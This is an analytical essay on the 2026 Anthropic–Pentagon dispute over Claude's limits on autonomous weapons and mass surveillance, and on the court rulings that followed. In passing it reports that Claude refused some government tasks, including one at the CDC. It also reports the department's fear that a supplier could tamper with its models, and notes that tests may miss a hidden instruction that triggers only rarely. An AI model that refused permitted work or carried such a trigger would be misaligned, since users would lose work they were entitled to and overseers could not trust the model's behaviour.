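Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses or be designated a supply chain risk. *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here’s Why* (Urwin, 2026) describes that label as previously reserved for companies from adversarial countries, such as China's Huawei. Hegseth also threatened nearly the opposite, to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as so essential that the government could compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

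Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here." The formal designation, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic later that day.

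### The department's argument

The department held that the law and elected officials should set the limits on what the armed forces do with a tool. Voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a practice, but Anthropic is unelected. If each supplier could add its own prohibitions, the rules for an operation would depend on whose software the unit was running.

A supplier's terms can also be unclear when the customer most needs to know them. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its exclusions. Later an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use. Still, a commander could reasonably want to know before an operation whether the supplier objects. Hegseth accused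 Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions.

The weak point in this argument is the word "lawful". The law may permit something only because legislators never imagined it, and in secret programmes the government's own lawyers are often the first to judge what the law allows.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic excluded weapons without human oversight because it believed that current models were not reliable enough to control them and would make mistakes that endangered soldiers and civilians. It excluded mass surveillance of Americans because it considered this a violation of fundamental rights, however well the models did it. Amodei also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

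Suppose an agency can legally buy people's location records from a data broker. Its analysts might have time to track fifty people, but a model could track everyone in the records and work out which churches or protests each person attends. Each purchase and search could be legal even though no legislature had ever voted to allow surveillance on this scale.

Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was declining to sell a service rather than vetoing an operation. The distinction is weaker if the customer cannot buy elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, which undercuts his charge of a veto. But Urwin reports that Claude was then the only model the department permitted for classified work, and Hegseth allowed up to six months to replace it. During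 those months, Anthropic's terms could constrain the military more than an ordinary supplier's would.

Anthropic knows more than its customers about how its models fail, but its claim about reliability was still a company's judgement of its own product. It also told the court that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Better test results might therefore have changed its position on weapons, but they would probably not have changed its position on surveillance.

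### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes with different routes for legal challenges. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. MeriTalk reported that the appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during an active conflict.

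On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Four weeks later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges ruled for the department.

| Issue | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the statute covers | The risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
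| Whether Anthropic was such a risk | No. It had stated its terms openly, and nothing suggested that it would sabotage its models | Yes. Its restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and the department could not be sure how Claude would perform |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential |
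| Chance to respond | The government gave no proper notice before it acted | The department gave prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision |

The difference comes partly from the statutes, since "any person" is broader than "adversary". The courts also reviewed measures of different breadth. Lin reviewed Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no statutory basis. The D.C. Circuit considered only the department's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain, which is much easier to defend.

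But the courts also disagreed about why the department acted, which the wording of a statute can't explain. Lin relied on Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "arrogance", Michael's friendly email of 4 March, and a change in the government's reasons. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it couldn't, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with future versions. The courts also viewed Claude's refusals differently. Lin discussed one instance, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit treated such refusals as evidence that Anthropic's restrictions could interfere with government work.

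On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government would probably appeal against Lin's decision too.

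For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but Lin ruled against the wider ban. Some contractors may go further than the law requires. Lawyers have advised contractors to consider whether to give up Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

Neither court decided whether the military should use AI for the two excluded purposes, or whether a supplier or the government should set such limits. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier, and the D.C. Circuit held that it could exclude one that refused an essential term. Neither court ordered Anthropic to change its terms. The rulings differ over what the department may do to a company beyond switching to another supplier. Hegseth never carried out his threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, so neither court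 ruled on that.

### What other companies agreed to

Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to lift their guardrails for government users in unclassified settings, according to Urwin. Late on 27 February, hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement that also covered classified work.

OpenAI's description of that agreement looks much like what Anthropic had asked for. The company said the department could not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons systems or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It would run the models in the cloud, keep "full discretion" over its safety software, and involve its own security-cleared staff. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that this set-up mattered more than the contract's wording, because a model available only through the cloud cannot be built directly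 into a weapon. Amodei told his employees that the safeguards were "safety theater". Sam Altman admitted OpenAI had rushed the deal. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a petition asking their companies to take Anthropic's position.

If the department objected to any supplier setting limits, it is hard to see why it accepted OpenAI's. OpenAI's exclusions may bind the department less tightly than the company's summary suggests, for example by forbidding only what the law already forbids. Or the department may have found the limits acceptable but not Anthropic's public defiance, which is close to what Lin found. Choosing between these explanations would require the exact terms of the contract, and the company's own blog post is not a reliable substitute for them.

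The technical arrangement is even harder to reconcile with the department's stated fears. In his memo, Michael warned that a supplier could interfere with its model during a battle. Anthropic had no access to its models after delivery, whereas OpenAI, by its own account, would be running the service, so OpenAI would seem better able to interfere. The department may have trusted OpenAI more.

### Facts, values or authority?

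Both sides argued from the fact that nobody fully understands how these models work. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*, an Associated Press story, that Justice Department lawyers said a model is too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like a piece of hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May. Anthropic could have used the same words to explain why Claude should not fire weapons. The Pentagon can reply that it feared deliberate tampering, which is a different problem from ordinary error. Tests on typical scenarios will show how often a model makes mistakes but may miss a hidden instruction that takes effect only in rare circumstances.

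Reliability was the easiest part of the dispute to resolve. Hegseth did not dismiss the concern, and in the district court's account of the negotiations, the department never claimed that Claude was ready to control weapons. The sides could have agreed to lift the exclusion once a model passed certain tests.

They would then have had to decide what counted as passing. If trials showed that a model mistook a civilian vehicle for a target in 2 of every 1,000 cases, and that human crews did so in 3, the department might conclude that using the model would save civilian lives. Anthropic might answer that a single fault could affect a thousand drones at once, and that nobody would be accountable for the deaths. Both would accept the figures but disagree about how much weight to give accountability.

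The disagreement over surveillance was about values from the start, and partly about meaning. The department considered any lawful use acceptable, while Anthropic treated the law as one test among several and thought it was outdated.

But authority seems to have mattered most. The department had worked under both exclusions for about two years without treating them as a threat, and it wanted the "any lawful use" clause from every supplier, whatever that supplier's models could do. Michael's email suggests that the negotiators could nearly agree on wording, but Trump and Hegseth wrote almost entirely about who was in charge.

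Openness helped less than one might expect. In the divided engineering departments that Lenberg and colleagues studied, people suffered from differences that nobody would discuss. Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed theirs in the press, and Michael's memo then listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason it had become a greater risk. Once a president has publicly accused a company of trying to dictate how the military fights, a compromise that officials could have signed quietly a week earlier looks like a surrender.

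### What contracts, law and outside review could settle

A better contract could have removed some of the friction. It could have defined "fully autonomous", for instance by stating whether the term covers a drone that picks its own target inside an area an officer has approved. It could also have replaced the emergency phone call with exceptions agreed in advance. But Anthropic could not have checked whether the department was keeping to the terms. Even under a permissive contract, Claude might refuse some uses that both parties had agreed to, because Anthropic also trains it to follow certain principles. And the department can turn to another supplier, which the contract would not bind.

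Congress could forbid or authorise each use by statute. This would respect the department's principle that the law should set the limits, and would address Anthropic's complaint that the law is out of date. A statute would also apply to every supplier, so no company would lose business by refusing. But a statute can't make a model reliable, and people under secret surveillance are unlikely to discover violations. If Congress authorised both uses, Anthropic might still refuse to support them, and the government would again have to choose between finding another supplier and trying to compel Anthropic.

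Independent reviewers with security clearances could test the models and inspect records of how the military used them. This would help most with reliability and with checking compliance, the two things a contract handles worst. The reviewers could report how often a model makes mistakes, although someone else would have to decide how many are tolerable. They would need more independence than the department's existing checks provided. Its regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk that Anthropic posed, but Michael, who was negotiating with the company, did it instead. The law also required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but Lin found no such explanation in his letters.

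The people with the most to lose, Americans who might be surveilled and foreign civilians living near a target, took no part in the negotiations. A group of Catholic theologians, many retired officers and the ACLU later filed briefs on Anthropic's side in the D.C. Circuit, but the judges were deciding whether the department could exclude a supplier, not which uses to permit. A statute would let Americans influence the rules on surveillance through the people they elect, but the foreign civilians would have no vote on the rules for weapons.
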